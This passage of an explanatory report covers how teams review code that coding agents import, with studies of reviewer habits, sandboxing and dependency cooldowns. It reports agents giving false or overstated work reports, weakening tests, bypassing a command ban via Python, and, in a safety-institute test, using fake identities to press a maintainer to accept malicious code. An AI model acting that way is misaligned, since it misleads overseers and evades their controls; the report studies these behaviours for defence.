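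The documentation also gives a limit of 300 files. In September 2025, GitHub raised this to 1,000 on a redesigned review page, which it began making the default in January 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The page has a mode for large pull requests that keeps only part of the diff in the browser at a time. GitHub warns that the browser's search may then miss text in the changes, so a reviewer who searches for a suspicious function name and finds nothing should repeat the search on a downloaded copy. In February 2026, GitHub said that only the largest pull requests use this mode (GitHub, 2026).

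GitHub also collapses generated files in diffs by default if the project marks them in a settings file called .gitattributes. This spares reviewers a lot of machine-written text, but the settings file is part of the repository, so an agent can edit it. If the agent marked everything in the "vendor" folder as generated, a reviewer could easily scroll past the whole import. Any change to .gitattributes is therefore worth checking before the reviewer relies on the rest of the diff.

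GitHub hides the line-by-line diff of large lockfiles by default and offers a summary, described in its *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request*. The summary lists each package that the change adds, updates or removes, with any published flaws. For a specific version, it can also show the release's age, the number of projects that depend on the package and, where GitHub knows it, the licence. Most reviewers will find this far more useful than the raw lockfile. GitHub still recommends checking the raw version, because the summary can miss edits that don't change a dependency and dependencies in a form that GitHub can't read. GitHub provides no such summary for vendored code, such as JavaScript files copied into the repository.

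### One import, as one commit or two

Suppose the agent copies 3,000 lines from the calendar project and changes 60 of them to fit the booking application. If it commits the result in one step, the diff shows 3,000 added lines, with nothing to distinguish the 60 it changed.

The agent could instead make two commits. The first adds the 3,000 lines exactly as upstream published them. The second contains only the agent's changes, which appear as 60 removed lines and 60 added ones. A program can check the first commit, and a person can read the second in a few minutes.

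1. The reviewer, or an automated job, fetches the calendar project from its known address and selects the commit that the agent recorded.
2. Git compares that version with the copied folder. Git calculates a fingerprint for each folder from the names and contents of its files, so if the agent copied a complete folder exactly, the two fingerprints match.
3. If they differ, Git can list the files responsible. There may be a good reason, such as an added licence file or an omitted set of examples, but the agent should account for each difference.
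4. The reviewer reads all of the second commit.

The recorded commit also has to belong to the real project. GitHub can display a commit from someone else's fork under the original project's address, so the reviewer should confirm that the commit is on one of the project's own branches. A formatter that runs before each commit can also spoil the comparison by rewriting most of the copied lines.

A team that knows the upstream commit could recover the 60 changes from a single-commit import by making the same comparison, so the pinned version is the essential part. Using two commits mainly saves the reviewer from making that comparison. On GitHub, the reviewer still has to select the second commit, because the default view combines both. Since December 2025, people have been able to review a single commit without leaving the redesigned page.

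Google follows much the same procedure. Its first change must contain the outside code as downloaded, which it calls a "pristine copy", together with Google's own files recording the licence and owners. The code doesn't have to build at that stage. Google also wants only one new package per change, so if a package needs another, each gets its own review. There are exceptions for some languages and for changes made by an approved import tool. Later updates don't need a pristine copy, and Google's edits go into the same change as the new version. That saves a step but mixes upstream's changes with Google's, which Regraft avoids by saving an untouched copy at every update. For some software that its main codebase doesn't use, Google keeps the original in one directory that nobody edits and puts all local changes in another, according to its *Vendor Source*.

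A faithful copy can still be unsafe. Matching fingerprints show that the agent added nothing in the first commit, but if upstream contained a backdoor or a known flaw, the host project now contains it too. The xz test files and the vulnerable zlib code in PointCloudLibrary would both have passed this check. The team still has to decide whether to trust the 2,940 lines that the second commit doesn't touch. The 60 changed lines can also affect the others, for example if the agent removes a length check that the copied code depended on.

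The method works poorly for a port. The agent could save the original in a first commit and replace it in a second, but if the new version is in another language, nearly every line will differ. The reviewer then has to compare what the two versions do.

### A review order for imports

For an import, it makes sense to start with questions that could end the review early, then check anything that runs automatically, and read the program logic last.

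1. Need. Google tells its programmers to check whether it already has a suitable library before they add another, because packages that do the same job tend to multiply and vary in quality. The booking application may already include a date library that handles repeating events. If so, nobody needs to read the 3,000 lines.
2. Origin and licence. The reviewer confirms the upstream address and commit, then reads the licence that applies to the copied files. If the team can't accept the licence, correct code won't help.
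3. Manifest and lockfile. Every new package should have a reason to be there. A calendar feature may well need time-zone data, but a lockfile change that also updates a login library needs a separate explanation. The reviewer also looks for install scripts and very recent releases.
4. Build and automation files. These can run before anyone uses the feature, sometimes with access to the team's credentials. They include build scripts, test settings and the files that define automated jobs. Instructions for coding agents belong here too. In OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, the software-security organisation warns that a malicious pull request, or the agent itself, can change such files to influence all later work.
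5. Network and credential use. Date arithmetic has no obvious reason to contact a server, read stored passwords or start another program. A text search will find the plain cases, but disguised code can evade it.
6. Adapted logic. The reviewer follows a booking through the 60 changed lines, including unusual inputs such as a rule with no end date, and compares the way the host calls the code with the way upstream called it.

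The step that takes the most effort comes last, because that effort would be wasted if the team rejected the import for its licence. It still deserves the closest reading, because a wrong date will affect users even if the rest of the import is in order.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a 2026 guide by the company's developer advocate Andrea Griffiths, gives a different order for a ten-minute review. The reviewer first judges the size and type of the change, then looks at files that control automated tests and builds. The reviewer next searches for new functions that duplicate existing ones, traces the most important path through the code, and checks security boundaries. In the last minute, the reviewer demands evidence, such as a test that fails on the old code.

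Both orders put automation files before application code. Griffiths treats any weakening of the automated tests as a reason to block the change, and she lists "|| true" among the shortcuts that agents take. But her timetable has no step for checking origin, licences or new packages. That is reasonable if the agent wrote the code for this project, because the most likely problems are then duplicated functions and faulty logic. With imported code, the team first has to decide whether it is allowed to use the code and whether it should. Griffiths gives no measurements to support her order. Her order and the case for checking an import's need and origin first both rest on arguments about saving effort.

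GitHub's general documentation on AI-generated code makes running the tests its first step and covers maintenance, licences and invented packages only in its fourth. When a change imports code, running the tests means running a stranger's code, so reviewers should check the lockfile and build files first unless the tests run on an isolated machine without credentials.

GitHub's default for its own agent supports this caution. When Copilot opens a pull request, the project's automated jobs wait until a person approves them, because the jobs may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define those jobs. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the wait. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes this as trading some security for faster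 test results.

### What should the agent supply with the diff?

A reviewer can ask the agent for much of what the diff omits. Large projects already require similar records from people. Google's *Document the Code and its Context* requires the source, the version, the date of the last upgrade and the names of two responsible employees. It also requires the full text of the licence, not just its name or a link. Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, records the exact revision and requires a statement of how the code will be updated. The record for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, has a field where the programmer lists every local modification or writes "None".

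For the booking team, a useful record would contain at least the following.

| The agent supplies | The reviewer checks it by |
|---|---|
| Upstream address and full commit identifier | Fetching that commit and comparing the files |
| Licence, with its full text | Reading the licence file and any notices in the copied files |
| Packages added, including transitive ones | Comparing the list with the lockfile |
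| Local changes and the reason for each | Reading the second commit |
| Commands run, including failed installations | Reading the session log |

A record of an agent's installations is more useful if it includes failed and abandoned ones, because the agent may have tried a package and removed it without leaving a trace in the lockfile. A project can require such a record before it reviews a contribution. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) proposes that projects specify in advance what evidence an agent's contribution must provide and who is responsible for it.

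The right-hand column is necessary because an agent's account of its own work is often inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of those sessions. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the evidence allowed. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying a fix worked when it didn't.

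Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests. Their scoring method was a rough one that compared features such as the description's length and the types of file it mentioned, and it caught 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Of 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions, 45% claimed a change that wasn't there, which was the most common fault, and 22% left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous when code is imported, because a reviewer who reads only "add repeating bookings" has no warning that a build script was edited.

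On the available evidence, people describe their changes no better than agents do. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared about 24,000 accepted agent pull requests with about 5,000 by humans and found that the agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly more closely. But a measure of overall similarity would hardly change if a description left out one sentence about an install script. False claims of finished work may be uncommon. In small test projects described in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent set-ups never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done.

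These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of statement. An agent describing its changes can work from the changed files, and anyone can compare the description with the diff. To check a claim that the tests passed, or that the agent ran only three commands, the reviewer needs the session log, because the diff doesn't record those events. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log, which is the sequence of tool calls it executed.

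Having a model summarise a long log brings back part of the problem. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), a team that tried this found that the summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. Even the full log won't show which files an install script opened, only that the agent ran "npm install". To find that out, the booking team would need a separate monitor that records which files each program reads and changes, and they would have to start it before the agent began work.

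## How well do people review agents' changes?

A clear diff and an accurate record help only if someone reads them carefully. Researchers have tested reviewers with planted flaws and studied what people do with agents' pull requests on GitHub and inside one company. Apart from one study of package updates, the research below does not separate imported code from code written for the project, so applying it to the booking team's calendar import takes some inference.

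### Experiments with planted flaws

In these experiments, researchers put a known flaw into a change, ask programmers to review it and count how many report the flaw. The researchers therefore know for certain what the reviewer should have found, which they wouldn't in a real project.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested reviewers on flaws in which a program fails to check data from outside. The calendar code would have such a flaw if it accepted a date rule of any length. Participants first reviewed the code without a hint. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to look again. As *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises the result, developers often missed a well-known, easily detected flaw, but a significant portion of those who missed it found it after the warning.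 This group evidently knew enough to recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it.

A real reviewer can't get that warning, because nobody knows in advance that the flaw is there. But any team could ask its reviewers to focus on security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this instruction in an online experiment with 150 people, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Reviewers who received it were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and its flaws.

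The booking team could easily add such an instruction to a review request. However, an eightfold increase can still leave many reviewers who miss the flaw. The participants also read the instruction only once, in an experiment, and it may soon lose its effect if it appears at the top of every pull request.

Both experiments predate coding agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes newer randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts, their code reading and their debugging, all of which reviewers need, and on average it saved no significant time. The result may not hold for an experienced reviewer in a familiar project, but imported code is often unfamiliar to everyone on the team.

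*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that adds small, realistic bugs to some of the code an AI system generates for students, who then have to inspect, test and repair it. A team could test its reviewers in a similar way by occasionally planting a harmless fault in an agent's pull request and checking whether anyone reports it.

### How long does a 3,000-line import take to read?

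The reading time is the number of lines divided by the reading speed. The speeds below are illustrative assumptions. A reviewer may read dense date arithmetic more slowly than the lowest speed and can skim a repetitive list of time zones faster than the highest. The last column gives the time for the 60 lines that the agent changed, if a separate commit makes them easy to find.

| Reading speed | All 3,000 lines | The 60 changed lines |
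|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 15 hours | 18 minutes |
| 400 lines an hour | 7.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 3 hours | 4 minutes |

At the middle speed, one feature takes a full working day to read, and few people could concentrate on a stranger's code for that long. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that reviewing is mentally demanding, and that the size of a change, how widely it is spread and how it is presented all affect the reviewer's load and the number of defects found.

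The agent may need only minutes to produce the same import, so the reviewer is under strong pressure to read less. Reading only the 60 changed lines is reasonable if the team trusts upstream for the rest. Neither column includes the installed packages.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) compares reviews of agents' and humans' pull requests. It uses the same 33,596 agent pull requests from popular GitHub repositories that Singla and colleagues searched for vulnerable dependencies. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, only AI systems reviewed 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

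Those figures have no human baseline, so it is unclear how alarming they are. Duma and colleagues therefore looked at repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and people. They first removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that automated accounts or AI agents had written.

| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
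| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With a person taking part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other human comments, apart from automation commands | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People took part in reviewing agents' and humans' work almost equally often. The overall figure is only 16% mainly because of the other repositories, where people took part in about 10% of agent pull requests, calculated by subtraction. How a project works therefore seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the change.

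The content of people's reviews differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions such as "fix this" or "run the tests again". A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only seeing a failed test. The last row combines detailed criticism with remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me" because the researchers could not reliably separate them. They also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read and silently approved them. They did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

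*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people had produced with AI systems and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in another collection of GitHub projects. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. It is debatable whether this counts as review, because the developer didn't write the code and can judge it with some distance, but also wants the feature and chose to delegate it. Agents' changes get independent review more often than humans' changes if such a developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less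 often if not. In the booking team, the person who asked for repeating bookings may well be the only one who looks at the calendar import, so the team would have to decide in advance whether that is enough.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Reviewers may read an agent's changes less closely after approving many sound ones. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

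The change seems to be specific to agents. In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a related study of habituation, found that approvals of human pull requests showed no clear direction while approvals of agents' pull requests rose. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so easier reviews probably don't explain the trend.

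Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose the most also reduced their comments the most. They argue that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line of a sound change has little to comment on, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The code could have improved, since companies updated these agents during 2025 and users may have learned to give them more suitable tasks. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that they can't rule out real improvement.

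The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests were mostly waiting in a queue, but the timestamps alone can't rule out more careful review.

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to go the other way. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% seen for human-written pull requests. Both results can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how often a person reviews at all, while Yu and colleagues looked at how experienced reviewers behave. Most of the fall also came after Yu and colleagues' study period.

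The same concern is greater for permission requests, because an agent may ask for approval many times in an hour and a wrongly approved installation takes effect immediately. The earlier predictions that developers will end up clicking "allow all" are plausible, but studies of pull requests support them only indirectly. A high approval rate wouldn't confirm them either, since most requests are harmless and an attentive user should approve nearly all of them. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into a long series of routine ones and compare how often users refuse the harmful ones early and late in the session.

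### How many security flaws get through?

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers take more care when a change concerns security. They found 675 such changes by searching the same 33,596 agent pull requests for security terms and using a language model to remove false matches. Then they ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the proposed change, and recorded only the new alerts.

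Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one alert. The most common alerts were for slow text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to overload a program, system commands built from unsafe input, and file paths that could reach outside their intended folder.

| | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-related pull requests | 354 | 219 | 102 |
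| With at least one new alert | 51 | 29 | 24 |
| Share with an alert | 14.4% | 13.2% | 23.5% |

The maintainers merged 51 changes that a freely available scanner would have flagged. Alerts were about as common among merged changes as among rejected ones. If reviewers had been finding and rejecting these problems, alerts should have been clearly less common among the merged changes. Many rejections had other causes, such as missing tests or a contributor who stopped responding.

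Some of the 51 cases may not be failures of review, because scanners can flag code that no attacker can reach, and a maintainer may have considered the pattern and judged it harmless. But reviewers' decisions had little connection with what the scanner found, which is a reason to give reviewers its results before they decide.

With the other measured factors held constant, pull requests had much better odds of acceptance when the project had usually accepted the contributor's earlier changes. Maintainers have good reason to use a contributor's record, because it saves time and is usually a fair guide, but an attacker can build one too, as the xz attacker did over two years.

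In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of "security-related", checked the matches by hand, and found 1,293 such agent pull requests in the same collection. Projects merged these less often than other agent pull requests and took longer to decide on them. The researchers see this as closer scrutiny, but some of the delay may again be waiting time. Rejection was more strongly linked to complex changes and wordy descriptions than to explicit security topics.

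Their paper also cites a study by Rebatchi and colleagues, the most relevant one to imported code. It examined security updates proposed by Dependabot, a GitHub program that suggests newer versions of a project's packages. Even these routine changes met considerable delays and rejections, which suggests that developers are wary of changing a dependency. But the delays don't show whether anyone reads the new version's code.

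### What happened when one company doubled its output?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

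| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows an increase of 2.09 times, calculated from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. He et al. attributed only part of this increase to AI, about 1.5 times, after comparing developers with their colleagues in the same month.

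The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical change also got larger. If the median sizes are a fair guide, the number of lines per reviewer grew by a factor of about 3.5.

Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer left written comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began replacing human review of some changes with AI review and automatic approval.

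When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The decline in review affected all changes, not just AI-written ones, because there was too much code of every kind.

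An import of 3,000 lines would be about 49 times the size of this company's median pull request. A reviewer who comments in three reviews a month is unlikely to spend a day on it unless someone schedules the time.

### Why doesn't a flat revert rate show that review worked?

Despite this, the company's merge rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that review caught everything.

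The merge rate is weak evidence of how well people review agents' changes, because it would also be high if reviewers approved changes without reading them. Reverts are more informative, but they happen only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it.

The revert rate can stay the same while a larger share of changes have unnoticed security flaws. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, reverts 20 because they visibly break something, and never notices security flaws in another five. A year later it merges 3,000, reverts 60 and fails to notice flaws in 45. The revert rate is 2% in both years, but the share of changes with an unnoticed flaw has tripled, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

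The worst problems in imported code are often the least visible, so a monthly revert rate can miss them. The zlib flaw in PointCloudLibrary and event-stream's malicious dependency would not have raised that rate while they went unnoticed, and neither would a missing licence notice.

There is better evidence that the agent code people accept is not unusually faulty. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from Python projects to see which had introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as prone to bugs as the humans', or less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This counts against the assumption that lightly reviewed agent code must be worse. But the comparison covers only bugs that left a trace in the project's history, so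 it also misses flaws that nobody has found.

### A maintainer who refused

Review can succeed even under deliberate pressure. In test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it.

The method resembles the campaign against xz, but this time the maintainer refused. One case can't show how often maintainers resist such pressure, and a tired volunteer with a long queue might give in.

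### Is review a safeguard or a formality?

Programmers disagree sharply about what this means. For an analysis published in July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and studied a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the arguments, and the researchers combined them by hand into a map of 26 factors and 67 relationships. The map shows what people believe, though some of the texts come from companies that sell review tools, and AI systems may have written others.

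Some people regard review as the last point at which a human reliably decides what enters the software. They argue that review matters more for agent-written code, because no human author can explain why the code looks as it does. They also say that careful reading helps a team understand its own product and helps junior programmers learn from senior ones. If people stop reading, they argue, nobody will be able to repair the code later. Some add that people review better when they remain responsible for the result and can't blame the AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that supports this, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

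Others think review at current volumes has already become a formality, or soon will. An agent can multiply a developer's output, but a team can increase its reviewing capacity only by adding people or taking time from other work. Tired reviewers skim, and tidy, conventional code makes skimming feel safe. As one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Some conclude that AI systems should do most of the reviewing.

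The two sides agree more than they seem to, because one describes what careful review can do and the other describes what reviewers do when they have too much to read. The experiments support the first, since reviewers found many more flaws when they knew what to look for, and the company's silent approvals fit the second. The sides disagree about whether teams will protect the time that careful review needs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI alone doesn't determine this, because a team can choose how deeply it reads and which changes need a person. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which people who review superficially understand less of the code, which makes their next review worse.

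Imported code may look even more polished than an agent's own work, because experienced programmers wrote it, so reviewers may trust it too readily. But code copied from a known upstream commit often has a history that reviewers can check. The calendar project's old discussions may explain why a strange-looking date check exists, whereas nobody can look up the intentions behind newly generated code. A port loses that advantage unless the agent records which original code each part came from.

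Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, work on it would stop, along with any release that depends on it, until someone understood it. These audits would be too much work for every pull request, but a small team could check whether whoever approved the calendar import understood the change by asking them to explain, without the agent's help, which packages came with it and what now runs during the build.

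## Which checks can be automated, and what do they leave to a person?

Automated tools can check an import at four points: before any outside code runs, when the agent chooses a package, when the diff is ready, and after the team has accepted the change. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement and address one threat in isolation. Many of the checks below follow fixed rules instead, so a persuasive README can't change their results. Each rule covers only a narrow risk, so a team needs several.

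### Before any outside code runs

The safest place to evaluate an unfamiliar project is a machine with nothing worth stealing. Terok, an open-source system by Vyskočil and colleagues, runs each of an agent's tasks in a container, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The agent can install and run anything inside it. If one of the calendar project's dependencies tries to steal credentials, it can search only the container. Terok also controls what passes in and out:

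- A firewall refuses outgoing connections by default, and the user decides whether to allow a new destination.
- A vault outside the container holds passwords and keys. When the agent contacts a service, the vault adds the real key to the request on its way out, so the agent can use a key it never sees.
- A separate copy of the project's repository receives the agent's commits, and a person decides which of them to forward to the real one.

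The firewall would probably have stopped the last step of 0DIN's demonstration, in which a setup script connected to the researchers' server. But an agent has to reach some outside services, and attackers can use those too. In August 2026 a worm spread through npm from keyv, a widely used package for temporary data storage. According to SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the worm uploaded stolen credentials to a public GitHub repository. A firewall that lets an agent use GitHub might allow that upload. The vault would leave fewer credentials for the worm to find, but the worm could still copy the project's source code.

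Vyskočil and colleagues describe Terok's design but report no tests against attacks, so its success rate is unknown. They assume that malicious code can't escape from the container, and they don't try to protect users from the company that supplies the model. They regard a list of forbidden commands as a much weaker defence. Some agents have reportedly got around a ban on the git command by using Git through Python.

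Isolation also protects only the machine where the agent works. If a reviewer accepts a change that leaves a malicious package in the lockfile, the package can later run on the build server or in the live application, where it may find real credentials.

Package managers can block install scripts as well. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm writes the approved packages into package.json. An approval therefore appears in the diff, where a reviewer can ask why, for example, a time-zone data package needs to run a script. By default, npm 12 also blocks dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address.

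The default settings in npm 12 would have blocked two methods that attackers had used two months earlier. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a group of tools for building web applications. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that they added a GitHub-hosted dependency whose script started the malware. In Mistral's npm packages, the same campaign used an ordinary install script.

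However, malware can also wait until a program loads it, as it did in TrapDoor's PyPI packages. On 14 July, attackers published malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, which developers use to describe how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found five versions whose malware ran when loaded, all published within about 90 minutes. An agent often loads a new package within minutes by running the project's tests, so the team still needs isolation.

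Some packages also legitimately need install scripts, for example to compile code for the user's machine. A team has to approve those scripts, and an agent could run the approval command itself to get past a failed installation. The new default doesn't help users of older npm versions. The keyv worm relied on install scripts, yet it spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours about four weeks after npm 12 came out, presumably in part because many build servers hadn't upgraded.

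### When the agent chooses a package

A company can require its agents to install packages only from a private registry of approved packages. Any other package name then produces an error, even if an attacker has registered it publicly. This would block slopsquatting and unfamiliar bait packages like PromptMink's.

Approving packages takes people's time. Bloom Security, a company that blocks risky packages for its customers, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, or about 16 per working day. Many are probably repeat installations of common packages, each of which would need approval only once. But approving a package by name doesn't make every version safe. With about 127 million downloads a week, keyv would have been on many companies' approved lists when the attacker took it over.

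Some products check each release as well as the package name. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends a "repository firewall", a product Sonatype sells, which quarantines suspicious releases until they appear safe. Such a tool can stop a malicious release before anyone has reported it, but only if the scanner flags the release as suspicious.

Registries are adding checks of their own. Since May 2026, npm maintainers have been able to use staged publishing, in which a new release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve it only after a malware scan finishes. With staged publishing on, a compromised build server can't release a package to the public without a person's approval, but the feature is optional,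 and the booking team can't turn it on for someone else's package.

Pinning keeps a new malicious release from entering the project automatically, but it doesn't help if the agent adds or updates a package while the malicious version is the newest. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) found that half of the organisations studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

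### Does it help to wait before accepting a new release?

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes a tool ignore any release younger than a set age, so that others have time to find malware in it first. The table shows how a seven-day wait would have affected attacks with a reasonably clear timeline.

| Malicious release | Published | Time until discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have kept it out? |
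|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream's new dependency | September 2018 | About 11 weeks | No |
| xz 5.6.0 | February 2024 | 5 weeks | No |
| s1ngularity, an attack on npm packages | August 2025 | About 4 hours | Yes |
| PromptMink's @validate-sdk/v2 | October 2025 | Still available after almost 5 months | No |
| Cline 2.3.0 | February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes |
| Axios | March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |

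A one-day wait would have given the same results. In these cases, either someone noticed the attack within hours or it lasted for weeks.

Broader reviews of attacks also support waiting before installing a new release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's finding that eight of ten supply-chain attacks could reach victims for less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and says a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

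Both reviews cover only attacks that people discovered, and fast, noisy attacks are easier to discover, so the reviews can't show what share of all malicious releases disappear within a week. Attackers can also adapt by delaying the harmful behaviour until the usual wait has passed, as Datadog warns they may. The malware in event-stream already stayed inactive everywhere except in its target.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others to install the release first, and that if everyone waited a week, malware would go unnoticed for a week. This is partly true. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was using a pre-release system, and it might have been found later if nobody had used new releases. But security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, as Socket did with the TrapDoor packages. The essay proposes that registries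 hold every release in a public queue and notify the maintainers, which would protect everyone equally and could alert a maintainer to a release they hadn't made.

#### When the new release is a security fix

Waiting also delays fixes, and *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that users often can't safely postpone security patches. A tool can exempt these patches only if a published advisory lets it recognise them.

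Suppose the calendar package's author releases a fix on 1 June and publishes an advisory on 5 June. A strict seven-day wait would delay the fix until 8 June, leaving the booking application exposed for three days after the advisory. With an exemption, the team could update on 5 June. In both cases, an attacker who studied the new code on 1 June would have at least four days to exploit the flaw.

Tools differ in how they handle exemptions from the waiting period. Dependabot opens pull requests for security updates immediately. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the version already in use has a published flaw. Others require the user to name an exempt package or switch off the wait for one command. An agent could do either, so the team should treat an exemption like any other change that needs approval.

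#### How many projects wait?

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, when the cooldown (a delay before updating to a new release) was optional, 135 of them (9%) adopted it. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Security was the only reason in 75 cases, and 43 of those followed a warning from an automated configuration checker. The study did not test how many attacks the delays stopped.

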